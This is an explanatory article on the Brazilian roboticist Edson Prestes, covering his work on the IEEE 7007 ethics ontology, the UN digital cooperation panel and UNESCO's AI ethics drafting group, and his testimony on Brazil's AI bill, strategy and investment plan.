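# Edson Prestes on Brazil and the Global South in AI Governance

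## Who is Edson Prestes, and whom does he speak for on international AI bodies?

Edson Prestes is a Brazilian computer scientist and roboticist. He is a full professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre, where he heads the Phi Robotics Research Group. Since 2016 he has served on international bodies that deal with AI ethics and digital policy, including a panel of the UN Secretary-General, the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and several groups at the IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), an international professional association that also writes technical standards.

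His main concern in this policy work is digital inequality, meaning unequal access to digital technology and unequal exposure to its benefits and harms, within and between countries. Brazil belongs to the Global South, a loose label for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia, which hold similar positions in world politics and the economy. Many of them also face a capacity gap: they lack the skills, money, computing power or institutions to build AI, regulate it or negotiate about it. Whether a Brazilian professor on a UN panel speaks for all these countries depends first on who put him there and on whose behalf he sits.

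### Training, and a turn in 2016

According to his UFRGS page, Prestes earned his first degree, in computer science, from the Federal University of Pará in the Amazonian north in 1996. He then earned a master's (1999) and a doctorate (2003) from UFRGS. He describes his work during these degrees in his introduction to the Brazilian edition of the United Nations' *A era da interdependência digital* (2020). He built database systems as an undergraduate, then applied neural networks, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic to simulated robots for his master's. For his doctorate, he controlled real robots using numerical solutions to boundary value problems. Roughly, the programmer assigns high values to the obstacles and a low value to the goal, computes a smooth surface between them, and has the robot follow the slope down.

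He stayed with this line of research until 2016, when he came across the debate on AI ethics and concluded that his training "was incomplete". He writes that hardly anything in his education had led him to think about what technology does to society. He began to compare AI systems with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found many that violated it. He also gives a more personal motive, his childhood in a poor family on the outskirts of Belém.

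His ethics work was closer to his earlier work than this account suggests. From 2014 to 2017 he helped organise a competition for robots that detect landmines. He was also vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 1872-2015, a standard vocabulary for robotics. The White House cited the standard in its 2016 plan for AI research. So he came to ethics with experience of getting engineers to agree on definitions, and he has used that experience ever since.

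### The IEEE, where people volunteer

According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in April 2016, with human well-being as its central aim. Prestes joined the same year and worked in committees on the humanitarian and economic side of AI, on aligning systems with human values, and on affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion). The initiative's main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations with an early version in 2016 and a consolidated one in March 2019.

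Several standards projects grew out of the initiative. Prestes became founding chair of the group for one of them, IEEE 7007, in 2017.

IEEE 7007 is an ontology, which in computer science means an agreed, formal set of concepts and the relations that can hold between them, written so that a machine can process it. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the part on personal data. John is a Person. A PDF of his medical record is Personal Data because it is about him. Hospital X, which is admitting him, is a Controller. The relation "consents to" links three things, here John, his record and the hospital. The admission is a Data Access Process, and the email that carries the PDF is a Personal Data Transaction. With these terms fixed, a lawyer and the programmer of a hospital robot can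 mean the same thing by "consent", and software can check whether a given transfer has consent.

Besides a small set of general concepts, the standard contains four such vocabularies, which cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. They mostly leave open what is right. Houghtaling and colleagues explain that the section on norms provides terms for stating that a robot followed or broke an ethical theory, without defining ethical behaviour in any particular setting. The group did take a position on responsibility. According to Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, the standard's rules don't allow an autonomous system acting alone to bear responsibility for any violation. It can share responsibility for an ethical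 violation only as part of a team under human direction, and it can never be responsible for breaking the law.

IEEE working groups of this kind are open to people interested in the subject, who don't need government approval to join. They take part as individuals and are mostly unpaid. The chair calls meetings, divides up the drafting and steers members towards wording they can accept, but cannot decide the content alone. The finished draft goes to a separate balloting group. Under the IEEE's usual rules, at least 75 per cent of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve. The drafters answer the comments submitted with the votes, and the board of the IEEE's standards arm makes the final decision.

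The process for IEEE 7007 took more than four years. IEEE approved the project on 18 May 2017 and the standard on 23 September 2021, and published it on 12 November 2021 (IEEE, 2021). Anyone can download it for free, which matters for readers in countries with a capacity gap.

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS Standard receives IEEE-SA Emerging Technology Award!* lists the group's officers as Prestes (chair), Sandro Fiorini (vice-chair), Mike Houghtaling and Babita Ramlal (technical editors), and Paulo Gonçalves (secretary). The eleven people who signed the 2023 paper give a fair idea of the wider membership. Three worked in Brazil (Prestes, Fiorini and Joel Carbonera), two each in the United States and Britain, and one each in Portugal, Italy, Hungary and South Africa. The society's award notice suggests that the standard could serve for teaching, for building up institutions,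 as a vocabulary for public policy and for cooperation between states, but it names no ministry, company or school that had used it in these ways.

### The UN and UNESCO, where the head of the organisation appoints

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the members of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (2018–2019). Prestes recalls receiving an official invitation on 8 June 2018 and mentions no nomination by the Brazilian government. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) lists twenty members, with the philanthropist Melinda Gates and the businessman Jack Ma as co-chairs. It states that all members serve "in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their respective institutions", so the country printed after each name, as in "Edson Prestes (Brazil)", does not indicate a national seat.

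Someone who serves in a personal capacity sits as an individual expert and does not speak for their government, although the UN's sentence mentions only institutions, not governments. Prestes works for a federal university, so the Brazilian state pays his salary. Four other members held ministerial office at the time, in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Botswana and Switzerland. It is easier to believe that a professor serves in a personal capacity than that a minister does, because a minister can hardly set aside their role in government.

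Brazil does not seem to have helped fund the panel either. Prestes names eight governments among the donors, including China and Switzerland but not Brazil.

Prestes served on the panel in a personal capacity, but its report is weak evidence of his own views because twenty people had to agree on it. In a note to his 2020 introduction, he explains that the introduction is not part of the original report and gives only his own views, drawn from his time on the panel.

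The UN has since opened up its selection process, but members still serve in their personal capacity. For its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, three UN agencies and offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly, where governments vote, appointed forty of them for three years.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed the older pattern. Its member states decided in November 2019 to develop a text on AI ethics, and its Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, then picked 24 people to draft it. Her invitation to Prestes is dated 11 March 2020. UNESCO (2020) called them "independent experts", which is looser than the UN's wording but has a similar meaning. They came from all regions of the world, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO to Develop Global Norms on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and O Popular's *Professor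 da UFG integra comitê sobre conduta de dados em inteligência artificial* describes Prestes as the only Brazilian. The group had a 24-month term and an elected chair, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*.

The experts met online because of the pandemic and wrote a first version between the end of March and the beginning of May 2020. In September, after a round of consultation, they delivered the text that became UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The text then passed to the member states, and delegates from 102 of them negotiated over it in 2021, as UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) documents. On 23 November 2021, 193 countries adopted the result. Any official Brazilian position was for Brazil's delegates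 to present in those negotiations, while Prestes had contributed earlier as one of 24 drafters. He writes that he is "deeply proud" of his part and that the text offers a chance to break the "power asymmetry" in AI, but he does not say which passages he worked on.

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's announcement, *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group*, overstated the legal force of the document he would help to prepare by calling it "an international law". A UNESCO Recommendation sets out what states ought to do but does not bind them.

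### Private forums and a foreign ministry, where one waits to be asked

Prestes sat on the council on the Future of Artificial Intelligence, one of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils. The Forum is the foundation behind the annual meeting in Davos. For 2025–2026 it has 35 councils of about twenty experts each, and membership is "by invitation only", according to the Forum's *The Network of Global Future Councils*. The councils produce ideas for the Forum and its partners, and no state has to adopt them.

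The Dutch government, not Brazil's, chose Prestes for one body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Netherlands launched the Commission at a summit in The Hague in 2023, and its foreign ministry invited him in 2024. Sources differ on his role. The World Economic Forum calls him a member of the Commission in *Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior*. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute that ran the Commission's secretariat, lists him in its *GC REAIM World Map* among the experts who advised the commissioners. The distinction matters because the final report, *Responsible by Design*, presents only the views of the chair and the commissioners. HCSS adds that it does not necessarily reflect the experts' views.

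Prestes wrote the first policy note in the advisers' series, a short one, with Nayat Sánchez-Pi and Maria Vanina Martinez. HCSS summarises it as a case for clear definitions and structured taxonomies, so that the different parties to military AI understand one another. This applies the idea behind IEEE 7007 to weapons. In its biographies of the advisers, HCSS (2024) also quotes Prestes as saying that he is a pacifist who will always argue for a total ban on AI in the military domain, though he thinks one improbable. The same quotation appears word for word under the names of Michael Raska and Ruttkamp-Bloem, so it is probably a copying error for at least two of the three and is not reliable evidence of Prestes's views.

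### Which posts he still holds

Several biographies of Prestes are out of date. IEEE TechEthics' *Edson Prestes* still lists him on the UN panel and in the UNESCO group, both of which ended long ago. The World Economic Forum's *Edson Prestes*, which has a 2026 copyright line, lists him on the Future of AI council, but the Forum's 2025–2026 list has no council of that name. The most careful recent biography, in ELLIIT's *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026*, was written for a research event in Sweden and describes the UN, UNESCO and Forum posts as former. GC REAIM closed in September 2025, according to HCSS.

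| Body | His role | Dates | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE global ethics initiative | Committee member | From 2016 | On his own list of posts; no end date found |
| IEEE 7007 working group | Founding chair | From 2017 | Current |
| UN digital cooperation panel | Member | 2018–2019 | Ended |
| UNESCO expert group on AI ethics | Member | From March 2020 | Ended |
| World Economic Forum council on AI | Member | Start date not found; listed in 2024 | Ended |
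| GC REAIM | Expert adviser | 2024–2025 | Ended |
| UNESCO AI Ethics Experts Without Borders | Member | From 2024 | On his own list of posts; no end date found |
| Global Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery | Member | Start date not found | Current |

So his firmest current positions are with professional associations. His IEEE group is working on a successor project, P7007.1, which will define and classify the risks of AI systems. The Experts Without Borders network is closer to governments, since UNESCO uses it to find suitable advisers for member states that want help with the Recommendation. In that role he would advise a state at its request but would not represent it.

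Some international AI bodies do have seats for Brazil, but other people hold them. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* consists of representatives nominated by thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In July 2025 Brazil's representative was André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo. None of the 24 posts that Prestes lists on his own page is a seat of this kind. The closest is "South American Ambassador" for the IEEE's technology ethics programme, but the title suggests that he represents the IEEE in South America.

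## What did he argue for on the UN digital cooperation panel, and what survived?

Prestes begins his case about AI with his childhood in Belém. In his 2020 introduction to the United Nations panel's report, he describes decent people there who turned to crime because they had no other opportunities, and people who died in the drug trade. He saw patients suffer in the queues of the SUS, Brazil's public health system, and doctors treat them as objects. The government neglected things as basic as sanitation. He and a few others escaped these conditions, but many people still live in them, with no prospect of anything better.

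He then asks what digital technology will bring to communities like this one, which the public authorities already disregard. What will happen to people there when machines take their jobs, or if AI enters everyday life without a wide debate about its effects or protection from its misuse? He also asks how people can keep their human agency, the ability to make their own choices without technology steering or manipulating them.

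He leaves these as questions, but they suggest an argument. Someone who loses a job to a machine, or whom an automated system wrongly refuses a benefit, needs a government that will retrain them or hear their appeal. People whose government neglects even sanitation can't count on that. So the same technology can do more damage in a poor neighbourhood of Belém than in a well-run city, whatever its designers intended. He offers this as testimony, with no figures on jobs at risk in Belém and no case of an AI system that harmed someone there. He still calls himself very optimistic about what science can do for people's quality of life.

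He connects these worries to the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In his view, systems violate the right to a private life when they invade privacy, and the right to gender equality when they offer men and women unequal opportunities. They violate the right to a fair trial when they discriminate against minorities, and the right to a decent life when they degrade the environment, for instance by running on non-renewable energy. The Declaration has an article on privacy but does not mention the environment, so the environmental link is looser. Such gaps are one reason to want a new text, which he asked for on the panel.

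### The panel's task and its members

Guterres set up the panel because existing forms of international cooperation seemed unable to keep up with digital technology. In his letter of invitation, he asked for a report in six to nine months with "fresh perspectives" on how to strengthen that cooperation. The panel counted more than a thousand mechanisms that already dealt with some part of the subject, up from 680 in 2015. It could only recommend changes to them.

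According to the UN's list of appointments, six of the panel's twenty members came from Europe, five from Asia and the Middle East, three from the United States, three from Africa and one from Australia. Prestes and Isabel Guerrero of Chile were the only two from Latin America. Seven members came from the Global South, if one counts China and the United Arab Emirates.

The consultation was large for the time available. Prestes reports 125 activities, including 44 digital policy events, 28 conversations with various communities and 22 online meetings with experts. An online call for contributions, open from October 2018 to January 2019, brought in 167 written submissions. In all, the panel and its staff dealt with more than 4,000 people from 104 countries, 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations. These totals don't show how many of the 4,000 people came from poor countries or poor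 neighbourhoods.

He describes making only one field visit himself, a three-day trip to Israel in December 2018 supported by the Israeli foreign ministry. He toured technology companies, a university and government offices, and was impressed by the "culture of failure" (a tolerance for ventures that don't work out) and by the use of technology courses to reduce poverty. He doesn't discuss how these lessons about building a country's technology sector might carry over to a place like Belém.

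### From AI ethics to a new declaration

A statement by Prestes survives from just before the panel first met. He was one of 979 people who answered when Pew Research Center asked, for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018), whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030 or reduce their autonomy and agency so much that they would not be. Pew collected the answers between 4 July and 6 August 2018, according to its *About this canvassing of experts* (2018). Of those who answered, 63 per cent were hopeful, though this was not a scientific survey.

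In his answer, which Pew Research Center (2018) placed among the proposed solutions, he wanted developers to think about other people and the environment first, and to prepare for even unlikely harms. He also wanted laws "at national and international levels" against harmful situations. If all this happened, he expected AI to improve daily life in every domain. He did not mention poverty or the gap between countries, as others did. Wangari Kabiru, who writes a blog in Nairobi, answered that most people would not be better off because the world's commitment to leaving nobody behind was too weak. His 2020 introduction presents the argument from Belém as an account of what had motivated him, and he may not have put it to the panel in that form.

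At the panel's first meeting, a video call on 24 August 2018, members suggested subjects ranging from cybersecurity to the future of work. Prestes urged them to focus on the ethics of AI. He argued that AI and other digital technologies would converge and affect every part of people's personal and working lives.

A month later the members met in New York and discussed six topics, and he gave the presentation on human rights and human agency. He showed cases of AI systems violating human rights, set out what responsible development would require, and described initiatives that suggested the Universal Declaration needed revising. At the end of the second day, the panel chose a broader framework based on values, principles, methods and mechanisms that could cover all six topics. His first proposal succeeded only in part, because AI ethics became one of many subjects in a report on digital cooperation.

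Human agency remained his topic. He took part in panel discussions on it and chaired online panels on what governments, companies and civil society should each do to protect it. He also gave an interview about it to the UN's Brazilian news service. *Prof. Edson é entrevistado pela ONUBR e fala sobre os riscos* (Pittol, 2019), a post on his laboratory's website, reproduces the headline, about a Brazilian researcher who warns that users risk manipulation in the digital world. The headline doesn't show how he thought the manipulation worked or what he would do about it, and his introduction only raises the question.

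His most ambitious proposal, which he writes that he defended many times, was a new universal declaration of human rights for the digital world. When the panel met in Geneva in January 2019, its members still hadn't settled whether the report should focus more on economics or human rights, and they could not agree on several points, including digital identity. Prestes writes that Scandinavian countries run digital ID systems for the benefit of the user, while there are many accounts of other countries using the same kind of system to persecute minorities or political opponents.

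Prestes gave up on the declaration after people he doesn't name convinced him that it was unworkable, because starting to draft one could open a "Pandora's box". The panel agreed instead on recommendation 3A, which he describes as softer. It asked the Secretary-General to have all UN agencies review how existing human rights agreements and standards apply to new digital technologies, and to invite governments, companies, civil society and the public to give their views.

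Recommendation 3A is softer than a new declaration, and it also rests on a different premise. It opens with the claim that human rights already "apply fully in the digital world". If so, the rights are complete, and governments and companies only need to work out how to apply them. A new declaration makes most sense if the list of rights has gaps.

### Was the fear of Pandora's box justified?

Prestes reports the disagreement in a few lines and develops neither side of it, so the arguments have to be filled in.

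One argument for a new text is that the drafters of the 1948 declaration had never encountered a system that ranks job applicants or learns which message will sway a particular voter. Judges can stretch an old article to cover such cases, but only after someone brings one, and people in the neighbourhoods he describes can seldom afford to. A short modern list would be easier for them to use. As a declaration rather than a treaty, it would also not need ratification. The 1948 declaration was not binding either, but governments later turned most of it into binding covenants.

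The UN's growth since 1948 is an argument against a second declaration. The General Assembly adopted the first by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, when the UN had 58 members. It now has 193, and some of them censor the internet or use digital tools to watch their critics. Any of these governments could bargain for weaker language on privacy or free speech in a new text, then cite it against the old one. A second declaration might also imply that the first had never applied online, although the UN Human Rights Council had affirmed in 2012 that it did. The panel's own disagreement over whether to use digital identity also supports caution, since its twenty experts had no government's instructions to follow and diplomats would hardly have found agreement easier.

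The objection is strong against rewriting the 1948 Declaration but weaker against a separate text that begins by reaffirming it. The European Union's institutions signed a declaration of that kind on digital rights in December 2022, though it covered only 27 countries, which already shared a binding charter of rights. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is a stronger counterexample, because nearly every country adopted it in 2021 and it builds on existing human rights without replacing them. It was not called a declaration of rights, which probably helped. Prestes was probably right to give up on a new universal declaration within a nine-month project, but governments did agree on new wording about AI and human rights within three years.

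### Decisions of life and death

Recommendation 3C also came out of long negotiation. According to Prestes, the argument was about computer systems that make life-and-death decisions, such as lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human decision. The panel concluded that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". It also wanted designers to build autonomous systems whose decisions people can explain, and humans to remain accountable for their use. Audits and certification would check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards.

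The recommendation does not mention weapons, and it proposes neither a ban nor a treaty. That vagueness may have made agreement possible among members who included serving ministers and a vice-president of Google. The part about standards is close to the work Prestes was doing at the time as chair of IEEE 7007, but he does not claim to have written it.

### What the panel as a whole said about inclusion

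The panel's twenty members jointly made the recommendations that bear most directly on digital inequality. The panel noted that its members endorsed the report as a whole but were not unanimous on every recommendation, so Prestes may not have supported every one.

- **1A:** By 2030 every adult should have affordable access to digital networks and to digital financial and health services, with safeguards against abuse such as the choice to opt in or out.
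- **1B:** A broad alliance that includes the UN should create a platform for sharing "digital public goods" (such as open-source software and open data) and for pooling data while respecting privacy.
- **1C:** Governments, companies, development banks and others should adopt specific policies for the full digital inclusion of women and traditionally marginalised groups.
- **1D:** International bodies should agree on a way to measure digital inclusion and publish the results every year, with separate figures for women and men.
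- **2:** Regional and global "help desks" should help governments, civil society and companies understand digital issues and build the capacity to deal with them.

Recommendation 2 is the one aimed at the capacity gap. It would give a small ministry somewhere to ask for help if nobody there can assess an AI contract or follow a negotiation on data rules.

The panel also called for far more diverse voices in digital cooperation, "particularly" from developing countries and from marginalised groups such as women, young people, indigenous peoples, rural populations and the elderly. These examples do not include the urban poor, among whom Prestes grew up, though the report elsewhere lists people in poor areas among those without safe and affordable access.

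The panel called internet access necessary but insufficient, and most of its inclusion agenda is about bringing people into the digital economy. Prestes's questions about Belém concern a different risk, that a family there with a phone and a connection may still lose work to automation or be harmed by a system it can't challenge. The parts of the report that bear on these problems are the human rights recommendations, 3A and 3C, and a call for "significant efforts" to help workers whose livelihoods technology disrupts. The panel did not turn that call into a numbered recommendation.

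### What the UN did next

The panel approved its report on 15 May 2019 and delivered it to Guterres on 10 June. Member states heard about it that afternoon in a two-hour session and did not vote on anything. The provisional programme, in the United Nations' *Briefing on the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), gave panel members 25 minutes to present their findings.

Consultations on each recommendation followed, and Prestes joined the one on 3A that November in Berlin at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. In his feedback form, *Post-Meeting Report for Funded Participants* (Prestes, 2019), he wrote that he had explained the human rights recommendations to policymakers. He believed he had convinced the Brazilians among them that the panel's work mattered, and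 he hoped they would help carry out some of it. He also backed "IGF Plus", one of the panel's three models for future cooperation, which would have strengthened the Forum. He wrote this within days of the meeting, so it shows his hopes more than what Brazil did.

Guterres responded to the panel's recommendations one by one in the 2020 United Nations roadmap. He kept the purpose of recommendation 2 but announced a network for digital capacity-building in place of the help desks, with a joint facility under the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Development Programme.

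Recommendation 3A shrank again when Guterres asked the UN's human rights office to write guidance for the whole UN system on checking new technologies for human rights risks before using them. The guidance, which came out in 2024, covers the UN's own use of technology. It is useful, but much narrower than a review of how human rights agreements apply to the digital world, and far from the declaration Prestes had wanted. The underlying problem remains. In 2026 the UN human rights chief complained that a few executives control AI without rules or accountability, according to Correio do Povo's *ONU critica concentração de poder na governança da IA*.

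The central sentence of 3C did better. Guterres promised an advisory body on AI in the roadmap and set it up in 2023, but it was UNESCO that took up the principle itself. Its 2021 Recommendation holds that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions that the panel had not, but governments had now formally agreed to a principle that twenty individuals had endorsed in 2019. Prestes worked on both the panel's report and the Recommendation, but nothing he has written about either shows that he brought the idea from the panel to UNESCO.

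In his introduction, Prestes hoped for a global agreement on digital cooperation in time for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, but the anniversary declaration contained only a short passage on the subject. Guterres made detailed proposals for such an agreement in the United Nations' *Un Pacto Digital Global* (2023), and governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

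## What has he said about Brazil's readiness, its AI strategy and its AI law?

While the UN panel was holding its first meetings, Prestes also gave a warning about his own country in an interview with the UN's Brazilian news service. The headline reads "Brasil 'vai ser atropelado' por revolução digital e automação, avalia especialista" (Brazil "will be run over" by the digital revolution and automation, specialist judges). Mantelli (2018), in *In an interview to ONUBR, Prof. Edson Prestes gives his opinion*, posted it on the website of Prestes's laboratory on 27 September 2018. The post contains only the headline, and no full text of the interview has been found, so his reasons and any remedies he proposed are unknown. The headline may also have left out a condition he attached to the prediction.

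Three and a half years later, he gave the Senate a much fuller account of what he thought Brazil should do.

### Testimony before the bill existed

In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft an AI law that would replace three earlier bills. Prestes testified by video at its first public hearing, on 28 April, and Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) is the official transcript. His testimony predates Bill 2338/2023, the main bill for a general Brazilian AI law, so it does not comment on that bill's text.

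He told the commission that regulation was urgent. He described AI as a "faroeste" (Wild West) with almost no human rights, because people knew what those rights were but not how to apply them to technology. This view is closer to the premise of the UN panel's recommendation 3A, that the rights already exist and need to be applied, than to his earlier argument for a new declaration.

He wanted the law to sort AI systems by risk. He thought a chatbot that recommends Chinese restaurants would need little regulation, but that the law should ban systems that manipulate people or make life-and-death decisions, in medicine as well as in war. He said a computer should not decide who gets a bed in intensive care, because a human specialist sees the whole case, while the system depends on limited data that noise, a badly built database or a hacker can corrupt.

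These are good reasons to keep a doctor in charge, but they don't obviously require a ban. A hospital could use software to rank patients and leave the decision to a doctor, and he didn't say whether the law should forbid that too. His example of manipulation was weak, because he described the "Blue Whale" suicide challenge as the work of a system, whereas in press reports human organisers set the tasks for the children.

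He took the same position on liability as IEEE 7007, that final responsibility for a failure must lie with a human being, never with a machine. He added that several parties may share it. For example, a company might build a foreign supplier's module into its system, perhaps because a government chose it, and a sensor might later fail. Investigators can assign responsibility in such a case only if they know how the system was developed.

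His remarks on profiling were the closest to his argument from Belém. He said an automated profile of him had once been wrong, and that he had some difficulty clearing it up even though he has a doctorate. He asked the commission to imagine someone who never finished primary school in the same position. He also warned that people in vulnerable communities who lack digital skills would never find a job, in technology or any other field. The profiling story is more useful to a legislator than that warning because it points to a specific remedy, a way to obtain redress when systems fail. He asked for this, along with impact assessments and continuing supervision.

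Prestes said little about Brazil's own capacity, but he said bluntly that all of the country's technology, including AI, comes from abroad. That is an exaggeration, as his own robotics laboratory shows, though it is true of the most capable AI models. He concluded that Brazil must cooperate with other countries so that it knows how to act when something goes wrong, but he did not call for it to build its own models.

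Prestes said that systems that surpass human beings might arrive in 200 years and were not a subject for the present discussion, a judgement that looks worse now than when he made it.

Three weeks later the commission's rapporteur, the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes, summed up four days of hearings with about 60 speakers. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she cited Prestes as saying that AI can affect every human right, which she saw as a reason for great caution and a broad debate. She also reported calls to ban systems that manipulate democracy or children, or that decide on life and death. The list resembles his, but she attributed the idea of bans to many of the panels.

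### What the bill would do

The commission's draft became the basis of Bill 2338/2023. Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk. The version the Senate passed forbids systems with "excessive" risk, such as those that manipulate people into harmful behaviour, social scoring by public authorities, and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It allows high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, medical diagnosis or access to public services, but attaches duties to them. These include algorithmic impact assessments (studies of whom a system might harm and how to prevent it) and measures against discriminatory bias, as Brasil de Fato reported during the Senate negotiations. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to R$50 million or 2 per cent of turnover for each violation.

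Much of this matches what Prestes had asked for, including the risk classes, the ban on manipulation and the impact assessments. The bill is more permissive about his intensive-care example, classing software that sets priorities for emergency medical care as high-risk rather than banning it. He has made no known comment on the bill's text, so it is unclear whether he accepts this compromise.

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber was still working on its text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. He had a practical reason to, since any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate, which has the final say on them.

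A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to comply immediately with strict rules from Brazil's electoral court. It is unclear whether the Chamber has taken up the bill again since the elections, and nothing indicates that it had become law by December 2026.

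### Rights against the burden on innovation

Just before Prestes testified in 2022, the federal judge Caroline Tauk argued for a lighter law. She had helped draft Bill 21/2020, one of the three bills that the commission was meant to replace. She said AI systems differ too much for one law of ten or fifteen articles to regulate them all, so Congress should set principles and let bodies with expertise in each sector write the detailed rules. In her view, the health regulator Anvisa could do this for medicine, and the National Council of Justice had already done it for the courts, which by then used more than 60 AI systems.

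Tauk also doubted that a right to transparency would work in practice, because nobody can fully explain some models and it was unclear whether an explanation should satisfy a layperson or an expert. She feared that a rigid law would hold back Brazilian AI and harm the country's market.

Others made similar points once Bill 2338 was in the Senate. The vice-president of the committee handling the bill wanted a lean text that would not hinder development, according to Senado Federal records of a hearing on self-regulation. Another Senado Federal transcript includes the argument that a broad law would soon be obsolete and that the civil code, the penal code and copyright law already cover many of the harms. Opponents also say Brazil could lose its chance to build AI for its own problems.

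Prestes answered in 2022 that a person's life matters more than innovation for its own sake, and that responsible companies would go on producing things of value. This argument works against a company that wants to sell a dangerous system, but it doesn't help a small Brazilian firm that has to pay a lawyer to prove its system is harmless. His better answer was the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a technology before they bring it to market. He argued that early testing matters because society can't easily withdraw a technology once it is part of daily life. He also recommended technical standards, which can work as a seal of quality that customers recognise.

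The best argument for a general law is that sector rules leave gaps, including some where the people with least power encounter AI. Mendes pointed to policing, where Brazil's data protection law applies only in general terms and there is no specific law. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), from a coalition of digital rights groups, argues more broadly that without regulation AI will perpetuate structural discrimination in society. Even Fabro Steibel of the Institute for Technology and Society, who urged the commission to think about innovation as much as risk, said the debate over police facial recognition is different in a country with deeper structural racism.

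Some supporters also question the industry's motives. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) recall that technology leaders asked the US Congress for extensive regulation in 2023 but took a very different position two years later, which they attribute partly to the industry's new closeness to the Trump administration. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the objections to the Brazilian bill are wrong. Mendes was also defending a bill she had helped to write.

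The two sides differ mainly over whether Congress or the sector regulators should write the detailed duties. Tauk approved of state intervention in proportion to risk, which is the principle behind the bill. Brazil imports its most capable models, which strengthens the case for a general law, because rules on use are one of the few ways it can influence systems designed elsewhere. The drawback is that many of the firms bound by such rules would be Brazilian ones that adapt foreign models.

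### Two plans, one with money

Brazil's science ministry issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (*Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, or EBIA) in April 2021, a year before Prestes testified. The strategy has nine themes. Three apply across all the others: law and ethical use, governance, and international matters. The other six are education, workforce training, research and entrepreneurship, use in industry, use in government, and public security.

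The strategy arrived three years late, partly because of the pandemic. Business and technology groups were glad to have one at last, but Nunes (2021), in *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante*, reported that it already needed updating. Critics mainly complained that it lacked concrete measures. It listed things the country should do but not their funding, their deadlines or who would do them, so nobody could show that the ministry had failed to deliver.

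The ministry (MCTI) did follow up, and its *Relatório de Acompanhamento das Atividades* for 2022 covers the work theme by theme. Under the strategy, the ministry and its partners set up 11 applied research centres in fields such as health, farming and cybersecurity. In 2023 the government announced it would revise the strategy to address its deficiencies.

President Lula then asked for something more ambitious, and in July 2024 the government presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024–2028 (PBIA). Its aims include advanced Portuguese language models, trained on Brazilian data, to strengthen the country's "sovereignty in AI" (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, 2024).

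This plan has a budget of about R$23 billion. *Radar Analítico* (2025), published by the party foundation Fundação Ulysses Guimarães, lists the two largest items as R$13.79 billion for innovation in business and R$5.79 billion for infrastructure, which together make up 85 per cent of the budget. Training gets about R$1.15 billion, and support for regulation and governance gets only about R$100 million.

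The plan is also less generous than its R$23 billion total suggests. R$12.72 billion of it is credit from public lenders such as the development bank BNDES, according to the ministry's slides in *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024). Companies will have to repay this. Another R$5.57 billion is non-repayable money from the national science fund.

This is still a serious sum compared with other governments' plans. The *Plano Brasileiro de IA* puts Germany's programme at R$29 billion over seven years and France's at R$14 billion up to 2030. But it estimates that private AI investment in the United States was R$380 billion in 2023 alone, more than sixteen times what Brazil plans to spend in five years.

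Prestes seems to have said nothing in public about EBIA. The evidence that he has also been silent on PBIA is weaker. It is only that his UFRGS page, which describes his international posts at length, doesn't mention EBIA, PBIA or the bill.

### Has Brazil been run over?

The 2018 headline gives no date or measure, so nobody can prove it right or wrong. If it meant that automation would soon put large numbers of Brazilians out of work, that had not happened by 2025, when unemployment fell to its lowest level since the current series began in 2012. But overall unemployment can fall even while particular occupations lose jobs, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

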